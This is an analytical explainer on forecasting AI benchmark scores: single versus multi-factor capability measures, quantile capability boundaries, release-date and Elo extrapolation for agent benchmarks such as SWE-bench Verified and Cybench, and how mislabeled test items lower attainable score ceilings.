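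### How many dimensions are needed

A single number, such as the first principal component (PC-1), captures most of the variation in benchmark scores. It is harder to tell whether adding a second or third number improves forecasts or only fits the existing scores more closely.

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same data, a July 2026 public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations.

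The test of structure counted the factors in the scores, which are hidden variables that explain why several benchmarks move together. A factor was kept only if it accounted for more variation than factors from random data usually do. The first factor's value was 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79. The second factor's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule there is one capability.

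To test prediction, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven for configurations not used in the fit. Errors are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark.

| Predictor | RMSE | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

Three factors cut the error by about 9%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and the reduction was nearly identical when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The error fell by 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five, so the benefit levelled off after four. On average, it fell slightly more for the eight other benchmarks than for the four work benchmarks.

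These gains are for linear regression. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the plain average, by five to six times the linear gain. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with and 96 configurations are few for them. But the benefit depends on the choice of regression, so it can't be counted on for a new benchmark. The folds also mixed older and newer models, so Zhu's result doesn't show that extra factors help predict the scores of later models.

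Ruan and colleagues' test is closer to forecasting, because they used weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones. Three principal components beat both one and four. This result may differ from Zhu's modest gain partly because of the targets, since an overall score is a poor guide to a narrow skill such as three-digit subtraction.

Kearns argues that the method of estimating capabilities also matters. In Kearns's study of a public leaderboard, ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which mostly tracked model size. Another fault of principal components is that they count each benchmark's noise as capability. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a few capabilities, which determine the scores apart from measurement error. This model predicted benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than an observational scaling law did. The two approaches estimate capabilities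 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of an extra dimension.

The most ambitious attempt is a four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI from August 2026. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It places groups of humans on the same scales as the models. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added two assumptions, that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis and that new releases in a model series tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently.

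This version predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis did, by about 1,000 (with an uncertainty of 33) on a logarithmic measure of how probable the scores were. But the data included humans, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models find the reverse. A single axis can't produce both patterns, so an unknown part of the gain comes from including humans and would disappear in a forecast about models alone. The two added assumptions accounted for a much smaller gain, about 107.

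### When one number is enough

A single capability score is a sensible default for a general-purpose model and a broad benchmark on which many models already score well above 0% and well below 100%. It works best when the models differ a lot in capability. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, so models released in the same month differ less on that factor and their particular strengths matter more.

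A single capability score fails most clearly for specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Milder specialisation also causes errors. Ho and colleagues' forecasts from a single score were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than forecast on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. If a developer trains a model towards popular benchmarks, the model's ECI will overstate its performance on tests the developer did not target. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among models with public weights.

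A score for a single field is often the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics or software benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, using the model's mathematics ECI instead of its general ECI raises the forecast from 50% to 62%. The field scores can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the pace of the general index.

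Using several capability scores instead of one is worthwhile when the target depends on a narrow skill, the benchmark table has fairly few missing scores, and the forecaster can check that the extra scores improve predictions for held-out models. If the target benchmark already has a long record of results, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating that record directly may work better than using a capability score.

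## Estimating the best score attainable at a compute budget

A developer that has fixed its pre-training budget but not its post-training would rather know what good post-training can achieve than how a typical model will score. Models built on the same base model can score very differently. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, listed more than 600 models built on Llama 3 8B. They all have the same pre-training compute, so any rule based on compute gives them the same forecast. A curve through the middle of their scores describes the average result, including failed experiments.

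*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade) estimates the best attainable score as a **capability boundary**, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed (the 0.98 quantile).

Zhang and colleagues don't use the single best score, because one unusual model can determine it. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The next-best scores on those benchmarks from models with the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that several developers usually reproduce a real improvement in method, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or training aimed at the benchmark. The best score also tends to rise as more people try, even if nobody's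 methods improve.

### Fitting a curve near the top

Fitting a high quantile requires a different measure of error from the one used in least squares. Quantile regression minimises the **pinball loss**, a sum of absolute errors weighted differently for models above and below the curve (Koenker and Hallock, 2001, *Quantile Regression*). For the 0.98 quantile, each point by which a model scores above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, and each point by which it scores below adds 0.02.

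These weights leave about 2% of models above the curve. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and two of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by a point reduces the loss from those two by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 and increases the loss from the other 98 by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so the total loss doesn't change. With three models above the curve, raising it would reduce the total loss.

The curve itself is the familiar sigmoid:

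boundary = y0 + L × sigmoid(a + b × log10 C)

The floor is y0 and the ceiling is y0 + L. Zhang and colleagues fit all four numbers to the data, keeping the floor and ceiling between 0 and 1 and b at or above zero, so the fitted boundary can be flat but cannot fall as compute grows. C is the base model's pre-training compute, estimated as 6ND, and excludes post-training compute.

Most of the data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order, so differences in prompts don't distort the comparison. The table has 4,576 models, and 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 open models from April 2024 to March 2026 that were missing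 from the leaderboard, and released the results as a data set called PROTEUS-2K.

Others have since checked the calculations. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) invited people to have coding agents reproduce papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. One resulting reanalysis, described in its *Executive summary*, refitted the curves to the released scores with newly written code and matched the published forecasts to within 0.05 points. It did not retest any models, so it confirms the calculations but not the scores.

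The reanalysis also found that the "98%" curve lies above 99.4% of the models. The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues smooth the sharp corner in the pinball loss to make the fitting easier. With their amount of smoothing, only models more than about 8 points below the curve pull it down, while closer models push it up. Removing nearly all the smoothing changes the forecasts at 10^24 FLOP by up to 4 points.

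### The forecasts at 10^24 FLOP

The table shows the published boundary for each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, next to the median that the reanalysis fitted to the same models. All figures are percentages of the maximum score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 29.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0 | 55.1 | 14.9 |
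| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions than MMLU | 56.3 | 40.8 | 15.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9 | 20.6 | 33.3 |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5 | 42.0 | 11.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4 | 31.5 | 10.9 |

The gap between median and best scores is widest on IFEval and MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training raises scores most on these two benchmarks and much less on the other four. A developer with excellent post-training could therefore underestimate its MATH Level 5 score by more than 30 points if it forecasts from the median. The error would be much smaller on GPQA.

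An ordinary developer should expect to score below the boundary, since by definition only 2% of models exceed the 0.98 quantile. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous in presenting it as a level that a developer can expect to reach with high probability using current methods. A developer that picked post-training recipes at random from those behind the leaderboard would need about 35 of them for an even chance that one beat the boundary, or about 115 if the curve actually lies above 99.4% of models. The boundary is still a sensible target for a strong team, which should do far better than random picks, although the data don't show how much better.

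The forecasts also rely on few large models. The data extend to about 10^25 FLOP, but models are already sparse at 10^24. The planned 10^25 run would be at the edge of the data, where the fitted ceiling matters most and rests on the fewest models.

### Testing the boundary on later models

To see whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, then each of the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next, which gives three tests for each benchmark. In each test they grouped the newer models by compute, measured what share of each group fell below the old curve, and compared that share with 98%. The average difference, ignoring sign, is the calibration error. They compared the sigmoid with three other rules:

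| Rule | Calibration error (points) | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all models, ignoring compute | 3.6 | 0.0062 |
| A separate score for each band of compute | 2.8 | 0.0050 |
| A more flexible rising curve | 2.4 | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 2.2 | 0.0049 |

The calibration figures are less impressive than they look, because a useless forecast can beat them. A rule that predicted a boundary of 100% for every model on every benchmark would have all models at or below it, 2 points more than the target. Its calibration error would be 2.0, lower than the sigmoid's. The pinball loss is a better guide because it also penalises a curve for being too high. If models average 40%, the useless rule has a pinball loss of about 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. The sigmoid's loss is 21% lower than that of the rule that ignores compute, which is decent evidence that compute helps predict the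 boundary. The more flexible curve performs about as well as the sigmoid.

The same asymmetry affects the claim that the boundary is stable on four of the six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report calibration errors below 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro, but the error can't be larger than 2 points when too few models exceed the boundary. The share of newer models that beat the old boundary is more informative. In the reanalysis, it was less than 1% on each of these four benchmarks, compared with 2.6% on IFEval and 4.8% on MATH Level 5.

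The old boundary held on the four benchmarks, in the sense that newer models rarely beat it. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models above the boundary rose from about 0.3% in the period used to fit it to 0.8% in the next, and only a share of 2% would count as a failure. Scores near the top may well have improved a little without the boundary failing.

On MATH Level 5, 7.0% of newer models beat the old boundary in the first test, 3.2% in the second and 5.1% in the third. The evidence for drift is much weaker on IFEval, where the share fell from 8.7% to 2.8% and then to 0.1%, so the result depends almost entirely on the first test. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, most of the difference between these two benchmarks and the other four disappeared, so the difference is at least partly related to time. Better post-training would explain it, but so would leaked questions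 or a change in which base models people were using.

The PROTEUS-2K models extend the check to a year after the leaderboard closed. The leaderboard's boundaries still lay above nearly all of their scores, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, mostly among high-compute models. This supports using the boundary as an upper limit, but it is weaker evidence that the boundary is accurate, since a curve that was much too high would also lie above nearly all the scores.

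The 54% forecast for MATH Level 5 is badly out of date. A separate fit that includes the newer models puts the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model at 94% by the end of the data. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on 12.8 trillion tokens.

The boundary can also stop rising clearly with compute, as happened on an earlier version of the leaderboard with older benchmarks. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the boundary jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, it had stopped shifting over time on all six benchmarks, but it still rose clearly with compute only on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other benchmarks were too old or had leaked into training data.

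### Larger runs and missing models

In their rolling tests, Zhang and colleagues scored each boundary only on newer models whose compute fell within the range used to fit it, so none of the tests involved extrapolating to more compute. This isolates the effect of time, as they intended, but it doesn't show how large the forecast error would be for a developer planning a run ten times larger than anything in the data. Ruan and colleagues' test on stronger models is more relevant to that developer, even though they forecast a different quantity.

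Zhang and colleagues also fitted boundaries to leading models, many of them proprietary, whose compute is known or estimated. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition did not. These curves describe models already in the data, so they don't test extrapolation either, but they give a reason not to use the leaderboard's mathematics curve for a leading model.

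The boundary also depends on which models people chose to build and submit. If 100 careless attempts that all score poorly are added to 100 serious ones at the same compute level, the boundary drops from just below the second-best score to just below the fourth-best, even though nobody's methods have become worse. Popularity can raise a base model's top scores, because hundreds of people try to post-train it while a less popular model gets a dozen attempts. The fit also leaves out the 20% of leaderboard models with no compute figure, and developers that publish token counts may differ from those that don't.

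### Base models that get worse with more compute

Zhang and colleagues also examined the official base models separately. Across families, a base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts the model's score before post-training.

This can happen even when extra compute doesn't harm a model. Most of these comparisons are between families, and an older model may have used more compute on worse data, as BLOOM did. A base model may also be able to solve a problem but fail to follow the instructions or give its answer in the expected form. Post-training can fix that, and larger models may gain more from it. This seems to be the case on MUSR, where larger base models had no clear advantage, but the boundary for post-trained models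 rose clearly with model size.

However, the method itself produces part of this contrast. Zhang and colleagues don't allow b to be negative, so the fitted boundary can't fall. The boundary also summarises the best of many attempts, while each base model contributes a single score, so the boundary would look smoother even if post-training added only random variation. Its lower pinball loss on later models is more convincing evidence that the boundary depends on compute.

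Zhang and colleagues reduced scores on the six benchmarks to principal components, the first three of which accounted for about 95% of the variation. Only the boundary for PC-1 rose clearly with compute, while those for PC-2 and PC-3 were almost flat. More pre-training compute therefore seems to raise the attainable overall score without much changing how far models can specialise.

### Estimating the boundary from fewer models

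Estimating a boundary for a new benchmark means testing many models, because only a few in every hundred are near the top. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to choose which ones to test. They assume that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its parameter count, so a 70-billion-parameter model costs as much as ten with 7 billion. Their method looks for the affordable set of models with the highest value of

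−(average variance of the curve) + λ × Σ log(n_b)

The first term is closely related to the criterion that Ruan and colleagues used to choose models. It favours sets that would leave little uncertainty about the height of the curve across the whole range of compute. In the second term, n_b is the number of chosen models in compute band b, and λ sets the weight given to an even spread. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it defined for empty bands. A second model in a band adds 0.69 to the sum, while a twenty-first adds only 0.05. The software starts with a few models spread across the range, then repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain per parameter. It needs only a rough first curve and each model's compute and size.

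Zhang and colleagues report that about 20% of the full testing budget is enough to recover nearly the same boundaries, and that 5% is enough for GPQA and MUSR. In the reanalysis, the average distance from the boundary fitted to all the data was 4.5 points with 5% of the budget, 2.2 with 20% and 1.3 with 50%. At 20%, the distance was only 0.8 points on GPQA but 4.4 on MATH Level 5, which is too large for many forecasters to consider the boundaries nearly the same.

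The saving is real, but it may not come from the selection method. In the reanalysis, spending the same budgets on randomly chosen models gave an average distance of 3.1 points at 5% and 1.8 at 20%. Random choice did better than the selection method at every budget except 100%, where there is almost nothing left to choose. These averages come from only three random draws for each test, so they don't prove that random choice is better. Still, a forecaster with a new benchmark could reasonably start by spending 20% of the full budget on randomly chosen models, without optimising the selection.

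## Forecasting agent benchmarks from release dates

Outsiders most want to forecast the scores of leading models, but they rarely know those models' training compute. They can instead forecast the best model's score by a chosen date. Pimpale and colleagues did this in February 2025 for three agent benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

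The forecaster doesn't have to measure compute or improvements in methods, because the release date is a proxy for both. But a curve fitted to dates assumes that their combined pace will continue. If developers ran short of chips or found a much better way to train, the forecast would not change until results from new models had changed the fitted curve.

### From date to Elo to benchmark score

The method has four steps:

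1. Keep only the frontier models, meaning those that were the best available when they came out.
2. Fit a straight line from release date to a capability score.
3. Fit a sigmoid from the capability score to the benchmark score.
4. Put the future date into the line, and put the resulting capability score into the sigmoid.

For their main forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Elo ratings come from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that people prefer A's answer is

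1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead in the rating wins 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. Unlike an exam score, the rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as new models beat old ones. It is also public for most leading models, including proprietary ones. But it measures which answers people like in conversation, so a model can gain points through a more pleasing style without getting better at fixing software.

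As a hypothetical example, suppose the best rating was 1,200 in January 2024 and 1,300 in January 2025, and that models with those ratings solve 10% and 30% of a benchmark. A linear trend puts the best rating at 1,400 in January 2026. The logits of the two scores are −2.20 and −0.85, so 100 rating points add 1.35. At 1,400 the logit is 0.50, which gives a forecast of 62%. If the best rating rose only 80 points from January 2025, the score would be 56%.

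The two-step method fits a straight line from release date to Elo and a sigmoid from Elo to benchmark score. Combining them gives a sigmoid in release date, the same shape of curve as fitting scores to dates directly. The advantage of the two-step method is that the line from date to Elo can also use models that nobody has run on the benchmark, which helps because agent benchmarks are expensive to run and few models have scores on them.

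### How much the backtest shows

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six routes. The two that went from release date through a capability score had the smallest errors, 8.2 points with PC-1 and 9.5 with Elo. All three routes that started from compute did worse. They still chose Elo over PC-1 for the real forecasts, partly because Elo was easier to obtain for leading models, whereas PC-1 needs scores from several benchmarks with comparable prompts.

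The backtest added one group of models to the fit at a time, so the first fit used only nine or ten of the 38 models, the second about 19 and the third about 28. These errors cover only the frontier models in the next group. On MMLU-Pro, that left about four models for testing the routes that start from release date.

With so few models, one unusual result can change the ranking. If four forecasts each miss by 8 points, the RMSE is 8. If one of them misses by 16 instead, the RMSE rises to 10.6, a bigger change than the gap between PC-1 and Elo. Averaging over six benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the benchmarks share many of the same models.

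The backtest also used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has no agent benchmarks. It supports using a capability score as an intermediate step in forecasting in general, but it can't show how large the errors will be on long tasks that involve tool use.

### Two forecasts for different amounts of effort

Agent scores depend heavily on **elicitation**, the work of getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools and scaffolding. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They based the low-elicitation forecast on 17 models that they ran with the same simple scaffold, without tuning it or using extra computation to produce answers, and the high-elicitation forecast on the best publicly reported scores.

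They forecast three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check it.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert's solution, so a model can score above 1.

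The RE-Bench forecast is based on published results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had put little effort into elicitation, so this benchmark has only a low-elicitation forecast.

The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores from around that time.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76–77% | +22 to +23 points |
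| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No fair match | |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | No fair match | |

The high-elicitation outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which lists the best scores at the end of 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* identifies the model that scored 80.9%.

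Both high-elicitation forecasts were much better than a forecast of no change. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the SWE-bench Verified record was 62% in December 2024, so a no-change forecast would have been 19 points too low. The best Cybench score had been 35%, so a no-change forecast there would have been 47 points too low.

### Why the simple-scaffold forecast was too low

The best match for the low-elicitation forecast is mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives every model only a command line. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports 76.4% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with this scaffold. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own team got 76.8% for Opus 4.5.

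Scores from nominally similar tests can differ by a few points. GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% in Vals AI's run and 72.8% in the run by SWE-bench's team. That team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that its February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits raised scores significantly, and it lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73% after the upgrade. But a difference of three or four points between testers can't explain a residual of more than 20 points.

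A more likely explanation is inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Pimpale and colleagues left it out of their forecasts and warned that this could make them too low. They had fitted almost entirely to models that improved through pre-training, except for a high-elicitation result that used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. By late 2025, leading models had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. In Vals AI's run, Opus 4.5 processed about a million tokens per problem. The comparison therefore matches the scaffold but not the amount of inference compute, and it can't show how much of the residual comes from each.

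The models had also become less dependent on elaborate scaffolds. The forecast for high elicitation was 33 points above the one for low elicitation, but the actual gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4 points. Vals AI found that later models scored lower with more elaborate software. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

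A forecast for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line, would need to specify the scaffold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% with a standard scaffold and 77.3% with Codex.

### Why the other SWE-bench forecast was too high

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, although the warning about inference compute would suggest a forecast that was too low. This is possibly because the older records in the fit included gains from better scaffolds as well as better models. If better scaffolds could add little more by 2025, extending the combined trend would overshoot. Faulty test items may also have made the last few points harder to gain.

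People made a similar mistake. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 forecasters predicted the best scores at the end of 2025, and their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. Some expected a rapid rise because developers were training specifically for this benchmark. The actual best score was lower, which Epoch AI found slightly puzzling and thought might be chance. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so to reach 88%, a single model would have had to solve about as many as all of them combined.

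The forecast's error looks smaller when measured in time than in points. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a list of published scores, shows Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, so the best score passed the forecast 87% no more than about three months late. When scores are rising this fast, an error of a few months can easily produce a 6-point residual.

### Cybench and RE-Bench

The Cybench forecast was too low even with high elicitation. Survey respondents did no better, with a median of 62%. Based on their written reasons, Epoch AI suggests that many relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend, and that they expected developers to avoid publicising strong hacking skills. Developers' incentives can't explain the statistical forecast's error, since the formula doesn't include them. Reasoning training and inference compute are more plausible causes, though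 nobody has separated their effects here.

The exact size of the Cybench miss is uncertain. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89%, not 82%, but Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. Depending on the other five, the full score could be anywhere from 78% to 90%, so the forecast was still at least 12 points too low. These are the developer's own tests, so they can't be fairly compared with the forecast that used the simple scaffold.

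Some reported RE-Bench scores exceed the forecast, but none come from a comparable test. Epoch AI reported a score of 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind later reported 1.04. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. The company used METR's scaffold with few changes, gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and counted the best attempt on all but one task.

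Taking the best of many attempts can raise a score a lot. If a model has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of finding at least one in 16 attempts. A residual from 0.73 would be meaningful only if the number of attempts, the time limit and the choice of tasks all matched.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* covers all seven tasks but only records whether each run passed or failed. Opus 4.5's 62% pass rate therefore can't be read as a score of 0.62, and it doesn't mean the forecast was too high.

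### When models would reach 90%

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would reach 90% on the first two benchmarks and match the human expert on RE-Bench. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Target | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | Passed by April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, low elicitation | January 2028 | Passed by September 2026 |
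| Cybench 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Almost certainly passed by February 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, low elicitation | June 2027 | No fair match |
| RE-Bench score of 1 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | Passed on five of seven tasks by November 2025 |

The high-elicitation forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was very accurate. Claude Mythos Preview was not generally available in April, but counting only generally available models would still put the actual date well inside the interval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% in Vals AI's test, was generally available by 24 July. The low-elicitation forecast date was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, ten models had passed 90% with mini-SWE-agent, and the best had reached 97%.

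Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates from February 2026, two months before the forecast interval began. Opus 4.6 would have reached 90% on the full 40-task benchmark by solving just one of the five tasks Anthropic did not run.

Pimpale and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times on random samples of their data, in which some data points appear more than once and others not at all. Each repeat gives a date when the curve reaches the target, and the middle 95% of those dates form the interval. This shows how much the forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data. It doesn't allow for progress speeding up after the last of those models, which is probably why the Cybench interval began too late. The RE-Bench interval included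 the outcome, but it was nearly eight years wide, so it would have been little use for planning.

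## Setting the ceiling of the curve

An S-curve has a ceiling, which forecasters usually assume is 100%. The choice of ceiling hardly affects how well the curve fits weak models, but it can change the forecast for a strong model by ten percentage points or more.

Take the two scores from the earlier example, 0.30 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.50 at 10^23, with a floor of 0.25. A curve can pass exactly through both points with any ceiling above 0.50:

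| Ceiling | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.257 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.257 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.254 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

With a ceiling of 0.9, for example, the odds are 0.05/0.60 = 0.083 at 10^22 and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 at 10^23, so they grow 7.5-fold per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, they reach 4.69 at 10^24, and the predicted score is 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.824 = 0.79.

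Testing a slightly larger model would help distinguish a ceiling of 1.0 from one of 0.6 far more than testing a smaller model. At 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the two ceilings predict scores of 68% and 57%. At 10^21 FLOP, the predicted scores differ by less than half a percentage point, and a test would need more than 50,000 questions for that gap to be twice the standard error.

Data from well below the midpoint determine only the product of L and e^a, where L is the ceiling minus the floor. Halving L from 0.75 to 0.375 lowers the ceiling to 0.625. If you also double e^a to compensate, the predicted score stays at 25.8% at 10^21 FLOP and falls only from 30% to 29.7% at 10^22, but it falls from 83% to 58% at 10^24.

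If s is the value of the sigmoid, a small increase in the ceiling L changes the predicted accuracy by s times that increase, and a small increase in the intercept a changes it by L × s × (1 − s) times that increase. While s is close to zero, the second effect is about L times the first at every level of compute, so data from that region can't separate them. The factor (1 − s) makes the two effects differ noticeably only as s approaches 0.5. The same problem arises when researchers fit a ceiling to reinforcement learning runs.

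### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

Weak models' scores can't reveal the ceiling, so the best available evidence is the share of questions that are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Any of these can make a model lose a point for a correct answer.

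Suppose a share e of the answer keys on a four-option test are wrong. A model that truly knows every answer scores 1 − e. For a model with true accuracy q whose mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options,

score = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e/3

A model that guesses, with q = 0.25, still scores 25%. The score is a linear function of q, so if true accuracy follows an S-curve, the score follows one with the same midpoint, slope and floor but a ceiling of 1 − e. Lowering the ceiling therefore corrects exactly for this kind of fault.

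A model can score above 1 − e by giving the wrong answers in the key. If it matches the key on a share m of the faulty questions and gets everything else right, it scores 1 − e + e × m. It might match the key because the key was in its training data, or because it learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, a model that rates other models' answers during post-training. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that it agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the questions their method identified as mislabeled, compared with 38% for its peers. If 10% of a test's labels were wrong, a model that got every correctly labeled question right would score 97.8% at the first rate and 93.8% at the second. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or tuning towards the benchmark, but can't tell which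 from the answers alone.

Their method fits a separate S-curve to each question, using answers from 114 models. Even here, they didn't trust a freely fitted ceiling. One mislabeled question got a ceiling of 0.73 because the fitting software found a poor solution. For each question, they compared a curve with a ceiling of 1 to a curve with a ceiling of 0. If the second fits better, stronger models give the official answer less often. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabeled, based on assessments from several strong models.

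### Measured error rates

The table shows the ceiling that each audit implies if models fail every faulty question, next to a high score from 2026.

| Benchmark | Faulty share | Implied ceiling | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath v1, Tiers 1–3 | 43% | 57% | |
| FrontierMath v1, Tier 4 | 40% | 60% | 97.6% (revised version) |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Roughly 18–33% | 67–82% | 65.0% |
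| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% | 84% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% | 70% | 80.3% |

The FrontierMath rates come from Epoch AI, which uses them to rescale scores on the benchmark's first version in its capability index. A score of 45% on Tiers 1–3 counts as 0.45/0.57, or 79% of what was attainable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

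OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 97.6% score on the revised tier, or 40 of the 41 private problems. If the model had taken the old version and failed every faulty problem, it would have scored only about 59%. Forecasts therefore needed a ceiling of about 60% for the old Tier 4 and close to 100% for the revised one, and applying either ceiling to the other version would have caused a large error.

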